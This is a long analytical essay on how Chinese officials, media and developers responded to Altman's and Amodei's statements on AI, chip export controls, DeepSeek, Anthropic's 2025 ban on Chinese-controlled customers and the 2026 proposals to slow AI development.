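In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly backed it. Altman also told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Within a week, American media reported that Altman would join the state dinner for Xi in Washington. Beijing directed its anger mainly at Amodei. China's commerce ministry criticised his essay, according to Stan's *Beijing calls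 Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), and the foreign ministry also rebuked him, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Altman's manner may be part of the explanation. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, was relieved that the guest would be Altman, "the people-pleaser", and not Amodei, who had just told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz is an American critic of both men, so this isn't evidence of what anyone in Beijing thought. But Altman has spoken warmly of Chinese engineering, calling the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'* (2026).

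Shultz also complained that Amodei brings up China every time, and Altman and Amodei do differ on China. By August 2025 Altman doubted that chip controls worked, because China might build its own factories or find workarounds, according to The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge*. Amodei was still asking for tighter controls on chips and distillation in July 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), a survey of that summer's statements by AI leaders, described Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the debate. His position gave Chinese officials less to attack than Amodei's did.

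The companies also restrict customers differently. OpenAI's 2024 block depended on where traffic came from, so it might hardly affect a Chinese company with servers or a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule applies to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate, so a Chinese founder in Singapore can reasonably take it more personally.

The dispute over chips seems the strongest of these explanations. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. If Washington agreed, China would lose something it wants. China lost nothing further from Altman's endorsement, and it would lose nothing from a Nobel Prize for Xi.

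Despite the contrast in September 2026, there is only limited evidence that OpenAI was treated more mildly throughout. OpenAI made its harshest statements in 2024 and early 2025, when Chinese officials rarely answered essays or submissions by American AI companies. As late as spring 2026, Duff found no coherent, state-led account of advanced AI in China. If Altman had written about "CCP-led AI" in September 2026, he might have received the same treatment as Amodei. That month, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also dismissed the whole American discussion, which by then included Altman's appeals, as "fear-mongering".

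A fairer comparison uses statements from about the same time. On 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no laboratory, including OpenAI, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for long, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had shared safety standards. Guancha, a Chinese news site known for its nationalism, translated the essay. In a note preserved in a repost on 华侨网, *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智”* (2026), the editor called the essay more informative than many outside critics and advised Chinese companies to measure how well they can monitor their models, as well as how capable the models are. The editor asked who would define the shared standards, but did not accuse Pachocki of wanting to hold China back. Evidently, a nationalist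 editor could take seriously a call to slow down when it came from an OpenAI scientist and did not include Amodei's demands about chips.

*Global Times*' Chinese website, Huanqiu (环球网), has also treated Altman as ordinary technology news. In October 2025, *OpenAI奥特曼:2026年AI将胜任研究助理 2028年前进化为合格研究员* (2025) reported his forecast of an AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully capable AI researcher by 2028, without commenting on politics.

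### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a common measure, which scores how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

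The plan is harder to read as containment than export controls are, because a shared ceiling would stop the leader first and give everyone behind it time to catch up. A Chinese critic could still object that Americans would choose what to measure and probably where to set the ceiling. Altman and Brockman also still made the national argument, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security.

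Chinese technology media covered the proposal within a day. AI Era (新智元), in *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), described Altman as slamming the brakes on superintelligence on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary and called the evening unprecedented in the history of technology. The article traced OpenAI's perplexity scores from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.73 for an unreleased model, and reported that Anthropic had announced a delay in training its next model five hours earlier. The financial outlet Caiwen (财闻), in *美国两大AI公司发文警示超级智能* (2026), described the OpenAI and Anthropic plans as complementary. Neither article contrasted a moderate Altman with a hostile Amodei, although Amodei had not softened his position on China.

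The business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) had been more sceptical in October, after Altman's remarks to OpenAI staff leaked. Altman had described three ways to govern superintelligence: an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the main laboratories, or a single company so far ahead that it could stop the others. He favoured the first and rejected the last, but said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime. In *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), Huxiu asked who was entitled to tell others to slow down when no company would do so first. One could ask the same question about the argument for a democratic lead, which gives a group of countries roughly the position that Altman would deny to a company.

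Neither *Global Times* nor any Chinese ministry appears to have answered the November proposal in its first few days. That is too short a time to conclude much, and Beijing was not ignoring the subject. Two weeks earlier, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, had carried a warning that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

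The clearest Chinese reply came from senior advisers and academics at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao would restrict only systems able to exceed their design or change their own objectives. Altman and Brockman might accept much of this, since they too want to keep building smarter AI and to tie restrictions to particular dangers. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gong also wanted companies to report accidents, as airlines must.

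The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, made the most damaging point against OpenAI's plan when he warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. A laboratory could then pass a threshold before showing that its safeguards were adequate. No panelist is reported to have gone easier on Altman for being more polite than Amodei.

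## Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and chip controls

In January 2025, two months before OpenAI told the Trump administration that DeepSeek was state-controlled, DeepSeek released a model that many people took as proof that American chip controls did not work. Amodei responded within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Many Chinese engineers who admired Anthropic's models reacted badly to the essay.

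### What DeepSeek had released

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released a general language model called V3 in December 2024. It reported spending just $5.6 million to train V3, which performed at about the level of GPT-4, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before answering. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on important tests and was about 27 times cheaper, according to Obsolete's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and on 27 January Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value.

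The case for export controls assumes that a company with fewer and worse chips will build worse models. DeepSeek seemed to have nearly matched the best American models at very little cost, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the controls. According to Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek had also released R1's weights, and small versions could run on a home computer. Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University, expected powerful reasoning systems to spread quickly and beyond the reach of any central regulation, including export controls (Deutsche Welle, 2025).

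### Amodei's reply on cost

In his reply, published on 29 January, Amodei said he thought people had misread a cheap model as a sign that chips no longer mattered much. A model's abilities rise fairly smoothly with the money spent on training it. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods and hardware lower the cost of reaching each level, by his guess about fourfold a year. But companies still spend as much as before, or more, because a smarter model is worth so much. American companies would soon use DeepSeek's efficient methods too, and they would have more chips.

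Amodei then compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Commentators had contrasted DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend, but they were comparing one training run with whole budgets. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee makes the similar point that DeepSeek's figure left out the hundreds of experiments that had produced the ideas for the final run.

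Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, according to Amodei. If training costs fall fourfold each year, a model as good as Sonnet should cost about a quarter as much a year later. He judged V3 to be worse than the American models by an amount worth another factor of two, so one-eighth of the cost would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much, which is a smaller reduction than the trend. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 cost about one-ninth as much, which is slightly ahead of the trend. Amodei declined to give the exact figure, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the actual ratio.

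Amodei estimated the gap from the models' training dates. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. He also wrote that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, so by his account the real gap was somewhat larger.

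Amodei was less impressed by R1, the model that had caused the panic. DeepSeek had taken V3 and added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. He thought this essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. The technique was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, so for the moment several companies could afford to build a good reasoning model. He expected this to change quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

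Amodei also denied that DeepSeek had been especially short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was a half to a third of what the major American companies had. In interviews he had called them all H100s, the best-known model, but he corrected this in the essay. Some were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips, and which the US banned from sale to China in 2023. Others were H20s, which were still legal to sell there and which he wanted banned. He did not think the controls could have kept out a few tens of thousands of chips, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, though he thought they would struggle to hide $100 billion.

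This is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had shown the controls to be useless. But Amodei played down the controls' effect on DeepSeek's engineering too much. He told Schneider a week later that Anthropic had noticed early on that there were ways to train a model despite the H800's slow connections. Unlike engineers in California, DeepSeek's engineers had to find such ways.

### One leading power or two

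Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that several American companies would certainly have the chips, and that if Chinese companies had them too, the result would be a "bipolar world". He doubted that the two sides would stay balanced, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, which he called a "unipolar world". AI that helps to build better AI might then turn this temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei wrote that well-enforced export controls were the only thing that could bring about a unipolar world.

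In the main text, Amodei hoped for a world in which the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage", and he didn't limit that lead to weapons. He said only in the tenth footnote that his aim was limited to preventing military dominance while sharing AI's other benefits. A reader in Beijing could fairly give more weight to the main text than to the footnote.

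### The charge that Amodei belittled DeepSeek

The best-known hostile reply is an article whose writer was shocked that Amodei would use the word "unipolar" so openly. GenAI Assembling published it in English as *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, and Coinlive published a longer, rougher translation as *Why Anthropic CEO is hostile to DeepSeek and Chinese AI*. The original Chinese publisher is uncertain. Coinlive credited JinseFinance, a cryptocurrency news service that was probably republishing it. PingWest, a Chinese technology site, or one of its sister publications is a more likely source, but this is a guess based on the team at GenAI Assembling, a networking group for AI founders and investors in the San Francisco area, which includes PingWest's founder, Thomas Luo.

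The writer claimed that many Chinese AI practitioners had publicly declared, overnight, that they had lost their basic respect for Anthropic and Amodei, but named none of them and gave no number. *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, describes a milder reaction in several WeChat groups of leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors to which its writer belonged. Many there thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out important facts and been rather small-minded. One member quoted the proverb "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter."

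Some of the article's factual objections rest on a misreading. The writer accused Amodei of using a rumour about 50,000 smuggled chips to prove that V3 could not have cost $6 million. But Amodei accepted the $6 million figure. He described the 50,000 chips as a mixture, of which only some had probably been smuggled, and used them to estimate what DeepSeek had spent as a company. The writer also accused him of forgetting the smuggling when he claimed that the controls worked, but it is consistent to believe that controls leak thousands of chips and can still stop millions.

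The writer made a stronger point about R1. Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. Western readers noticed the omission too. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of them called it strange and quoted the team behind a well-known reasoning test, who considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. That reader wondered whether the big American laboratories already knew the method, which Amodei could have addressed.

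Most of the article is about Amodei's motives. It argues that R1 threatened Anthropic's business, because Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model and its prices were the highest in the industry, while DeepSeek's were among the lowest. The writer guesses that Amodei was playing down R1 to prepare the way for a new Claude with stronger reasoning. Anthropic did release such a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than a month later. The longer version adds that Anthropic was being tough on China to get noticed, because it wanted government contracts and had no part in Stargate, a privately funded data centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank that Trump had announced at the White House.

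Anthropic had a commercial interest in chip controls, but the timing doesn't support the suggestion that Amodei took up the cause to please Trump. He had already called for blocking adversaries' access to chips in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published a month before Trump won the election. The article begins by contrasting the kindness of that essay with the hostility of the new one, as many readers did, but both essays call for restricting access to chips.

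### Whether controls can stop AI from spreading

An engineer whom Geopolitechs did not name wrote a rebuttal that people in the same groups widely shared and praised. It is a better reply than the article, partly because he accepted most of what Amodei had written about DeepSeek. He saw DeepSeek's work as excellent engineering with known tools, not a Chinese miracle or a new architecture. He thought any team with enough money and skill could have done it in 2024 or 2025, and DeepSeek happened to be first. Amodei had said nearly the same thing when he called V3 an expected point on a falling cost curve.

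The engineer disagreed with Amodei about policy. He granted that controls made it harder for Chinese teams to get the best chips and might delay some breakthroughs, but argued that in the long run capital markets, complex supply chains and China's own hardware would make AI impossible to seal off. He said researchers everywhere build on the same published papers and open code, so DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero even without any data from OpenAI. (Amodei had taken no position on whether DeepSeek distilled American models.) The engineer rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons and compared AI instead to energy, semiconductors and cloud computing. He predicted that the United States would not monopolise AI and that China, Europe, Japan and India would all take part. He concluded, according to Geopolitechs, that controls and model races "may shape the tempo of AI development" but will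 not stop it.

Amodei did not believe that controls could keep AI out of China for good, so this reply is weaker against him than it would be against someone who did. When Schneider (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, put to him Nvidia's view that restrictions would only build up Huawei, he agreed that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He called that span "almost irrelevant" because he expected the decisive period to fall between 2026 and 2030, and he wanted the controls to produce a larger lead in those years. His forecast is not far from the engineer's, since the engineer accepted that there would be a delay and Amodei accepted that the technology would eventually spread.

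Amodei and the engineer disagree mainly about whether anything decisive can happen during the delay. If AI develops like electricity or cloud computing, a country that gets it two years late loses some business and then catches up. If AI can produce a century of scientific progress in a few years, as Amodei thinks possible, a two-year delay could settle the balance of power. The engineer assumes the first and Amodei the second, but neither argues for his assumption at any length. The nuclear example does little to resolve the question, since the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a rival.

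The engineer could have pressed Amodei harder on the size of the lead. Amodei planned to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety, but he had just put DeepSeek only seven to ten months behind, or a little more, so the safety work would have used up most of the actual lead. Theft could also erase a lead faster than the controls created it. One LessWrong reader thought China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately, though another replied that it would probably lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale.

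The same reply would apply to open-weight models, on which the spread of AI increasingly depends. Amodei thought the excitement about open weights was mostly a distraction. He asked Schneider whether a flash drive with a model on it would help a citizen resist an autocracy that had the biggest computing clusters. His point about scale was fair, but the engineer claimed only that the technology would spread, and it has, since anyone can download these models.

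### The ChinaTalk interview and China's government

The interview appeared on 5 February, a week after the essay. Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested at withholding hard-to-find information about biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think current models were dangerous in this way, but thought they might be within a year or so. He hoped that DeepSeek's engineers would come and work in the United States or, failing that, take AI risks seriously where they were.

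Schneider's joke that the interview would not go viral in China was only partly right. Several WeChat accounts published full translations, including the passages on export controls and strategic competition, according to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto*. One translation that contained the exchange about authoritarianism was taken down, but others that included it stayed up, as did a complete video on Bilibili. Chinese readers could therefore find Amodei's explanation that he objected to a form of government and had nothing against Chinese people. Wallstreetcn's translation of his next big essay, a year later, gave its readers no such explanation.

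Many commentators focused on the job offer and the safety test. The WeChat account AI Trends All-Weather (AI趋势全天候) agreed that AI safety mattered, but warned against people who use it to cover for what is officially called "technological hegemony". Ten Years of Venture Capital (风投十年) found it an astonishing double standard that Amodei had called DeepSeek unsafe and wanted to cut off its chips, then invited its staff to America. Some replies were more relaxed. On Weibo, the user Baoyu (宝玉xp) noted that Amodei had described DeepSeek joining the top companies as a milestone, and that many X users thought he was accidentally advertising it.

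The most careful reader was an investment blogger at Zichuan Investment Notes (子川投资笔记), who understood Amodei's argument that a larger lead leaves more time to make AI safe. The blogger objected that this implied China was responsible for the risks of American AI. The objection is fair, because American companies still decide how fast to go, even if Chinese competition gives them a reason to hurry. The blogger also thought Amodei wanted talks only on Western terms, which is roughly right, since he wanted the United States to negotiate from strength.

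Hardly any of the replies dealt with what Amodei said about China's government. In the essay he described DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers, but "beholden to an authoritarian government that has committed human rights violations". Neither the engineer nor any of the commentators ChinaTalk quoted mentioned this. The hostile article came closest, with a closing lament that American AI leaders had submitted to nationalism while Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and most of his Chinese peers were cosmopolitans. Even if that is true of Liang, it doesn't address Amodei's worry about what the state could make Liang do.

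The Chinese replies to the essay, some of them very good on technology and economics, left its main moral premise unanswered. That doesn't mean the writers agreed with Amodei. Writing about chips is safer on a Chinese platform, because defending the government against a charge of human rights violations requires repeating the charge.

### The gap by late 2026

Later events have supported the engineer's view more than Amodei's. The period in which several companies could build good reasoning models did not pass quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and anyone could download it. As of December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the best American ones, far less than two years. There is little sign that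 the gap has widened since Amodei estimated it at seven to ten months.

The US government did not follow Amodei's policy, so this is an imperfect test of it. The Trump administration restricted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and reversed the restriction that summer. By January 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei called the decision "crazy". Tighter controls might have widened the gap, which might not exist if there had been no controls.

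Still, it is hard to say what evidence would have changed Amodei's mind. He could defend the controls either way, by saying that they work if Chinese models fall behind or that they have loopholes and need tightening if the models catch up. In May 2026, Anthropic cited loopholes, along with talent and distillation, to explain how Chinese models were catching up. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's papers and Amodei's essays to religious doctrine, and the comparison is fairly apt on this point. A fair test would require knowing how many chips a company like Moonshot actually used. If it built K3 with a small fraction of the chips its American rivals had, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

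Amodei could also answer that his argument was never only about the gap between models. A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" needs chips to run as well as to train, and with a tenth of the chips, China could run only about a tenth as many copies of an equally good model. The controls may still be greatly limiting the number of copies China can run. The engineer's prediction about Chinese hardware has yet to come true. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*, China reportedly has a working prototype of a chip plant that uses extreme ultraviolet light, a technique only ASML has mastered, but it is still behind on chips.

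## Anthropic's September 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled customers

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei asked the US government to keep chips out of China. In September 2025, Anthropic acted on its own and stopped selling Claude to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world.

### How the ownership test works

Anthropic's terms already barred companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from its commercial services, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. But the terms were based on location, so a Chinese group could buy Claude through a subsidiary in a permitted country. Anthropic closed that route on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The new rule covers any organisation controlled through ownership from a country where Anthropic does not sell. That includes every company more than 50 percent owned, directly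 or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

The word "headquartered" matters because a test based on place of registration could have missed companies like Alibaba and everything they own. Alibaba is registered in the Cayman Islands but runs its business from Hangzhou.

Anthropic did not explain how to count ownership through a chain of companies. In a hypothetical case, a technology group in Hangzhou owns 80 percent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 70 percent of a software firm in Singapore. The firm has local customers and 40 engineers, none of whom has ever worked in China. Multiplying the two stakes gives the group 56 percent of the firm, so the engineers would lose Claude, even though Anthropic sells it in Singapore. If the group owned only 60 percent of the holding company, the same calculation would give 42 percent, but the group would still control the firm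 through the holding company. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably cover that case.

If a Chinese citizen starts a company in Singapore with personal savings and local investors, the company passes the 50 percent test, which is based on corporate ownership and not on the citizenship of individual owners. The company could fail the test if the founder later sold most of the shares to funds based in Beijing.

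The ban is contractual, and no American law required it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to follow its supported regions policy, and a company that breaks the terms risks losing its account. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. OpenAI's earlier block was based on customers' location.

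### Anthropic's reasons and what it gave up

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff prefer. It said their subsidiaries could therefore use Claude to build products that ended up serving China's military and intelligence services. Anthropic was also open about a partly commercial concern, that the subsidiaries could use distillation to improve their own models and compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

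An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule closed a "loophole" (*Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, 2025). The executive put the effect on global revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's sales were then running at a little over $5 billion a year, so a loss of $250 million would have been about 5 percent, a real sacrifice for a company still losing money. The estimate also means that Chinese-controlled companies had been buying a great deal of Claude, including while Amodei was urging Washington to be stricter about chips.

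The executive expected rivals to pick up some of the lost business but thought the rule would draw attention to a "significant problem". The newspaper noted that the Trump administration, which wanted a meeting with Xi, had introduced almost no new controls on technology for China. So Anthropic was trying both to deny Claude to Chinese groups and to set an example for its own government. Another person told the newspaper that the policy was partly aimed at the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

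Three months later Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, presented the rule to a US Senate subcommittee as proof of good faith. He testified that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to bar majority-Chinese-owned companies everywhere. He also warned against letting American models help Chinese AI platforms spread around the world. In September the company had written mostly about democratic interests and allies, but Chhabra emphasized American "dominance," his own word. A Chinese official who read both statements would have had some reason to think that the references to democracies were mere rhetoric.

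### Three official answers

At the foreign ministry's briefing on 5 September, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked about the ban. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered in three sentences, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025* (2025). He said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that China opposed "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues" and turning them into weapons and tools, and that nobody gained from doing so.

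Guo began an answer about Mexican tariffs with the same words that day, then criticised restrictions on China at some length, so the phrase is not evidence that he hadn't been briefed. It lets a spokesperson object to a practice without confirming a report or naming a company. The rest was also standard, and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) used nearly the same formula in 2026 when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. It said that China always opposed "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and trade, and also complained that Chinese companies were being stigmatised.

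Guo's answer about Anthropic was mild by the ministry's standards. At the same briefing, he warned the Philippines that it would "pay the price" for hosting a Taiwanese official, but he made no threat against Anthropic. Beijing was probably in the same awkward position as when OpenAI withdrew, because Beijing itself keeps American chatbots out of China.

The science ministry's newspaper was sharper. In *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, Liang and Hu (2025) called the announcement "heavily charged ideologically" and said it falsely accused foreign entities of using American technology to serve their armed forces and spies. They left open whether Anthropic had acted from "corporate self-awareness" or under political pressure, but advised the company to focus on innovation and not become a pawn in the "politicization, instrumentalization, and weaponization" of technology,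 a stock phrase of the foreign ministry.

Most of the column argues that the ban would not work because Chinese companies had DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, believed in self-reliance, and released open models while American companies were closing theirs. It says Anthropic would lose money and the experience of serving one of the world's largest AI markets. As evidence of opinion, it cites comments on Reddit, an American forum blocked in China, where one user called the ban a "nothingburger".

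The point about self-reliance was reasonable, and the open Chinese models were real. But Liang and Hu offered nothing to support the word "falsely". They did not discuss whether Chinese law can force a company to cooperate with the security services, which is the premise of Anthropic's case. They could have argued that the law is narrower than Anthropic thinks, or that American law grants similar powers. The column appeared in English in a new series meant to correct foreign misconceptions, so its readers might have wanted to hear that argument.

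CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, offered little argument. Its report, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, drew on AFP's copy and gave the 50 percent test, the revenue estimate, Cook's view that the commercial effect might be modest, and Guo's reply. It mentioned "national security risks" but didn't specify them, leaving out Anthropic's warning about military and intelligence services, which RTÉ carried in its own version of the AFP report. News agencies send out several versions of a story, so CGTN's editors may not have removed the warning themselves. CGTN's report ended with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it was accused of pirating.

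The three answers differ mainly in who was speaking and to whom. None of them announced a countermeasure.

### Twenty million free tokens

Chinese AI companies treated the ban as a sales opportunity, as they had when OpenAI withdrew. Within hours, Zhipu released a kit for moving from Claude to its GLM-4.5 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Zhipu promised 20 million free tokens, three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier, and a package for developers at a fraction of Claude's price. KrASIA's *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (2025) reported that Moonshot also tried to win over the displaced users.

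Switching took almost no work, which was the main attraction. Zhipu built its service to accept requests written for Claude. According to its instructions, developers need to change only the web address, access key and model name in their code. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, can also run this way, so a subsidiary that had lost Claude could keep using Anthropic's program with a Chinese model.

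The offers show that vendors expected demand, but not how good the replacement was. DataFunSummit's *When Claude Leaves China*, an article from a Chinese developers' community, described the ban as a direct blow to companies that relied on Claude for research and writing. It traced the rapid growth of Chinese models but conceded that they still fell short of foreign ones. This account is more useful than the *Science and Technology Daily* column because it came from people who would have to switch.

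### How developers reacted

Another post from a Chinese technical community, translated as BestHub's *Why Anthropic Is Banning Chinese-Controlled Companies from Its AI Services*, said that Anthropic "frames China as a hostile force". It supported this with a sentence about preventing misuse by "adversarial actors", but Anthropic had written "authoritarian adversaries". The change may be an accident of translating the sentence into Chinese and back, but dropping "authoritarian" removes the objection to a form of government and leaves only the hostility to China. Wallstreetcn's cuts to Amodei's later essay had the same effect.

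Ten months after the ban, developers on Zhihu discussed it in more practical terms. Alibaba had just told its staff to stop using Claude Code, after users discovered that the program contained hidden code for spotting people in China. A question about Alibaba's decision drew 315 answers and 1.6 million views, and ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) translated the most popular answers. In one, which got 784 upvotes, a user called gingercat wrote that Claude's maker was the American company second most unfriendly to China, after TikTok, presumably joking about TikTok's forced sale in the United States.

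An answer by a user called Morgan got 1,472. Morgan wrote that the big technology companies' unofficial policy on Claude Code had long been to "secretly use it". The companies could not buy it, so employees arranged their own access, and managers ignored this or even reimbursed them. Morgan also wrote that programmers at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu rarely used their own companies' coding tools. Morgan expected every large company to ban Claude Code by the following Monday, but Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, found that this had not happened.

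Votes on Zhihu are a poor measure of opinion, but other reports support Morgan's claim that Chinese programmers preferred an American tool to the ones their employers made. Morgan also had little to gain from admitting this.

### Whether Chinese companies stopped using Claude

Some customers stopped using Claude, at least officially. ByteDance halted its use on the company's own infrastructure and said it would rely on domestic models, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance cuts use of Claude after Anthropic blocks China access*. By 2026, however, it was letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, five employees told the *Financial Times*, as summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. The engineers connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

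Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, went further by giving employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through a company network connected to its Singapore entity. The ownership rule was written to prevent this arrangement, which was still working ten months later. It broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban*.

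Smaller users bought accounts from resellers or used services that relay requests from abroad. *WIRED*'s *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* found that Anthropic's safeguards had often failed, and quoted academics and engineers who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. In January 2026, the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and nearby Liangzhu. None was using a Chinese coding tool, though Wang allowed for some confirmation bias. Osawa's spring 2026 article *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* concluded that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because businesses got around its restrictions.

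The market researcher IDC credited Alibaba's coding tool, Qoder, with 47.6 percent of the Chinese market. Ding suspected that the figure came from asking companies which tools they had officially adopted, which would miss engineers with private Claude accounts.

No one has published a figure for total Chinese use before and after the ban, so its effect is hard to measure. The ban probably reduced open purchases by large groups and moved much of the remaining use to private accounts and resellers. Anthropic still gets paid for a subscription that ByteDance reimburses, so it may have lost less than the executive's estimate. It also knows less about who is using Claude, which is a serious drawback for security. Anthropic has a name and billing address for a subsidiary with a contract, but it may have neither for a reseller's customers.

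Anthropic responded by tightening enforcement. It checked signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, shut down resale services, and began asking some customers for government identity documents and a photograph of themselves. Each measure affects individuals more than corporate owners.

### Yao Shunyu's resignation

The best-known personal response came from Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on training Claude at Anthropic. He left later in September 2025, after less than a year at the company, and joined Google DeepMind. (Another AI researcher whose name is also spelled Yao Shunyu left OpenAI at around the same time and went to Tencent.) On his personal website, Yao explained that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's anti-China statements, especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation".

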